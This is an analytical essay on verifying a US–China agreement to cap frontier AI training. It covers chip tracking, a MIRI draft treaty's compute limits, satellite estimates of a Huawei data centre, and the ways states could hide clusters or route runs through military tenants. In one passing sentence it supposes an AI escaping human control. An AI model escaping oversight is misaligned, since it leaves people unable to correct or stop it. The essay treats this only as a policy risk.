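Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so each side could count the other's missiles from a distance. With satellites, the distinction became harder to draw. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it,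 and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons.

Frontier AI falls into the same category as anti-satellite weapons, and would even without military-civil fusion. The same model file can summarise customer complaints or intercepted messages, and converting it to military use may take only a download and some further training. General-purpose models are also spreading through offices, factories and military staffs.

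Military-civil fusion makes compliance even harder to check because it discourages the separate suppliers, sites and designs that made missiles easy to recognise. If the PLA built all its own AI, its systems would be easier to distinguish from civilian ones, although its laboratories would be harder to enter.

The overlap between civilian and military AI is a strong reason to doubt that states can control military AI as a category of weapon, but a weaker reason to doubt that they can cap everyone's training. An inspector enforcing a cap would measure how much computing a training run used, which doesn't depend on whether a military or a company ordered it. But rival states have never agreed to limit a component as basic as a computer chip, so there is little precedent for judging whether they could. Inspectors may also still have to enter buildings that contain secrets, a problem that a cap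 doesn't solve.

### Five things to check

| What inspectors check | Must they tell military from civilian users? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | No | Misses chips already sold or smuggled |
| Data centre power | No | Shows a site's size but not its work |
| Large training runs | No, if one cap binds everyone | Requires access to the site or the chips |
| Model tests | No, if they measure what a model can do | Covers only the models that testers receive |
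| Use on military networks | Yes | Requires access to military secrets |

Chip production is the easiest place to start checking compliance because few companies are involved. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI processors, and that two or three companies dominate the fast memory these processors need. Inspectors can count chips at the factory regardless of who will buy them.

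Inspectors would also need to check China's own chip industry, but the supply of fast memory limits how many chips it could hide. The research group Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of usable fast memory in 2028, its chip output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Testers can also evaluate a model without knowing who uses it. A test of whether a model can break into a network gives the same result whether the user is a bank or the PLA. But a government could withhold its most capable military model, and the testers might never learn that it existed.

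There is no easy way to check a limit on military use. If China and the United States agreed that AI would never choose targets without human approval, inspectors would have to examine software inside command systems, where the same model might also translate documents and plan fuel deliveries. Neither military would allow that. Outsiders would probably learn of a breach from a leak or a war, so the agreement would have to rest on each country's self-interest and concern for its reputation.

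### A draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers expect that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Their draft would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China. They accept that the political will for this does not yet exist.

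The draft limits the number of arithmetical operations that go into training a model.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No report needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Advance report, then written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 | Banned |

These limits are strict enough that the draft would have banned DeepSeek-V3, which Chinese developers released in December 2024 and which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training, and operations are easier to count.

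The draft's limits would be enforced by tracking chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a standard AI chip, would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, with serial numbers where available, and would update the register every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would still count until inspectors had watched it being destroyed.

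The threshold of 16 follows from the training limits. At half their maximum speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so someone with a small undeclared cluster could do modest experiments but would struggle to complete a banned run.

The draft is a restraint on development, so nothing in it stops an army from using the models it already has.

### A data centre with two customers

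Suppose a Chinese data centre has the computing power of 20,000 H100s. A commercial lab rents the equivalent of 18,000 and a PLA unit rents the other 2,000.

A lab that wanted to train a model with 5 × 10^23 operations would report the code, the data and the expected size of the run to American and Chinese inspectors, who would decide whether to approve it. The lab would worry about its trade secrets, but nuclear and chemical companies already work under similar oversight.

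The PLA unit wants to adapt a published model to its own documents. It can use up to 10^22 operations without telling anyone, but its 2,000 chips would reach that limit in less than 90 minutes. For a larger job, it would have to show inspectors the military documents it was training on. The draft forbids inspectors to take data away, but they would still have seen it. The PLA would refuse, and so would the Pentagon if Chinese inspectors asked.

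Scher and colleagues anticipate this problem. Their draft lets sensitive facilities use more automated monitoring and give foreigners less physical access. That may work for a separate military site, but at a shared one it creates a loophole. The lab could pass a forbidden run to the military customer, whose 2,000 chips could complete 10^24 operations in less than six days.

A better arrangement would put the PLA's chips in a separate hall and connect them to each other with slow cables. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model. The PLA could then use its models but not easily train large ones, and an inspector could confirm this by counting chips and checking cables, without reading military documents. The draft lists such connection limits among its options. New training methods that need less communication could make these limits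 ineffective, which is one reason the draft also restricts research.

At that site, China would have to undo some of the sharing that fusion encourages. It would lose convenience and flexibility but keep its models, so it would give up fairly little to make inspection possible.

Beijing would find it harder to accept two other parts of the draft, which require each country to register where its AI chips are and authorise "protective actions" against a country that breaks the rules, including cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. Scher and colleagues present it as an advantage that concentrated chips are easier to disable. A government that feared attack would see the register as a list of targets, which is the sort of information Coe and Vaynman expect states to protect.

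The agreement's rules for surprise inspections are too weak. A country must open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the agreement's executive council agrees unanimously. The United States and China would be the council's first two members, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory.

### Horinger from above

Outsiders already monitor Chinese data centres without permission. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye estimated for Epoch AI that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia had a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*).

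Cottier and Bye started with cooling equipment. AI servers give off a lot of heat, so the number and size of the cooling units on a building indicate how much power its computers can use. They excluded one zone at Horinger because its buildings, though nearly identical to the others, have far fewer cooling towers. Blurred fan blades and what looked like water vapour helped them judge which buildings were running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a dated record of the site, lists three AI buildings in operation by August 2026, with 170 megawatts of power for computing.

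The number of chips is less certain because satellite images don't show them. Cottier and Bye inferred the chip types from Huawei's estimated sales and the date each building opened. Their 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even the top of that range is far below Colossus 2, so this uncertainty does not change the main comparison.

Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves a range of users, but a satellite image cannot show whether the PLA is one of them or whether a training run has breached the draft's limit. At half speed, the whole site could perform 10^24 operations in about three and a half hours. One percent of it could do so in about two weeks while using less than two megawatts, a change too small to notice from orbit.

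Satellite images are still better evidence than company announcements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared the two at sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee and found that they did not always match.

National totals are much less certain than estimates for a single site, and are too rough to base a treaty on. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses demand for AI to estimate a minimum of about 558,000 H100-equivalents. If only a fifth of the chips are in use at any time, the total rises to 2.8 million. The difference is nearly 28 times the capacity of the Horinger site. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by March 2026. Those chips alone would come to about 690,000 H100-equivalents, which suggests that ChinaTalk's minimum is too low, although some may not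 have been installed.

### Hidden sites and rented chips

Large data centres are hard to hide, but a small one is enough to exceed a low training limit. The next table gives Scher and colleagues' judgements of how easily authorities could find a cluster, along with the time the cluster would need for a training run at the draft's limit and for one a hundred times larger. The times assume that the chips run at half speed and work together perfectly, so real runs would take longer.

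| H100-equivalents | How easy to find | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Difficult | 4 months | 32 years |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would be a serious threat to a low cap on training but a minor threat to a higher one. Negotiators would therefore have to choose between a low cap, which gives more protection if everyone obeys it, and a higher cap, which they could enforce with more confidence. Scher and colleagues choose the low cap because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

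Fusion gives a state more places to hide such a cluster. A thousand chips could sit in a defence university or a state-owned telecoms company and have a plausible civilian purpose. Sales records would help, because even a secret programme has to get its chips from somewhere. Whistleblowers would help too, and the draft treaty protects them from retaliation and offers them asylum abroad. But a Chinese engineer who reported a PLA project to American inspectors would still be taking an enormous risk.

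Chinese labs also use chips outside China. According to an October 2026 South China Morning Post report, relayed by the Russian trade site ServerNews, China has remote access to foreign computing equivalent to an estimated 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is more than 12 times the capacity of Horinger. It is rough because, as *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out, cloud providers do not publish what Chinese customers rent.

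The PLA is unlikely to put secret documents on a foreign server, but it could download a model that a commercial lab had trained abroad and published. Inspectors who watched only Chinese territory would miss the training run. The draft closes this gap in member countries by monitoring all chips there, regardless of who rents them. A separate ChinaTalk article, also called *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, recommends the simpler step of requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. That would help to find the chips a lab rents, but it would not show whether the PLA would later use the model.

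### Models that already exist

Inspections cannot recover a model that is already public. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models above their draft's main training limit in mid-2025, many of them open-weight. The draft limits how much further training these models can receive, but not their use. A PLA unit could do a good deal of useful adaptation below that limit.

Efficiency gains could make the draft's limits less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. On that trend, a developer in late 2026 could match DeepSeek-V3 with about 3.3 × 10^23 operations, well under the draft's cap, and after two and a half years a single chip could do what 16 do now.

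The draft responds by restricting research that would make training more efficient. Inspectors would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, which is a manageable number to monitor. But a few people with ordinary computers could work on a better algorithm inside a military institute that no foreign auditor could enter. The research restrictions are the least convincing part of the draft, but without them the cap would allow more capable models every year.

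### Whether to aim lower

Many specialists would not attempt any of this yet. MacCarthy and Schonander, for instance, would start with shared testing methods. Governments could also agree to limit conduct instead of capabilities, such as by promising not to use AI to attack each other's power grids. Such a promise needs no inspectors in peacetime, since the victim would notice an attack. But the victim might not know who was responsible, and if an AI escaped human control, a response after the damage could be too late.

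Scher and colleagues reply that delay makes verification harder. Chips spread to more places, and governments that come to see AI as decisive may build secret data centres, which probably did not exist on a large scale in 2025. Delay could also remove the main advantage of a training cap, which is that inspectors don't have to decide whether a job is civilian or military. Once a model is dangerous merely to run, inspectors have to monitor use as well as training, and they need to make that distinction again. The open-weight models of 2026 suggest that this is already happening for cyberattacks.

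The two positions are closer than they appear. Scher and colleagues describe a staged path that starts with joint declarations and research on verification, moves to confidential exchanges about data centres and advance notice of large training runs, and only later adds binding limits. Starting modestly could also prepare governments to act when political conditions improve. Vaynman's 2026 book argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*.

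Among these early steps, declaring the location and capacity of data centres would do more for verification than sharing test methods, because outsiders could compare the declarations with their own estimates. For example, a declaration of 60,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger would be consistent with what Epoch AI has seen there. If China declared only 10,000, it would have to explain why the site has more cooling towers than that many chips would need.
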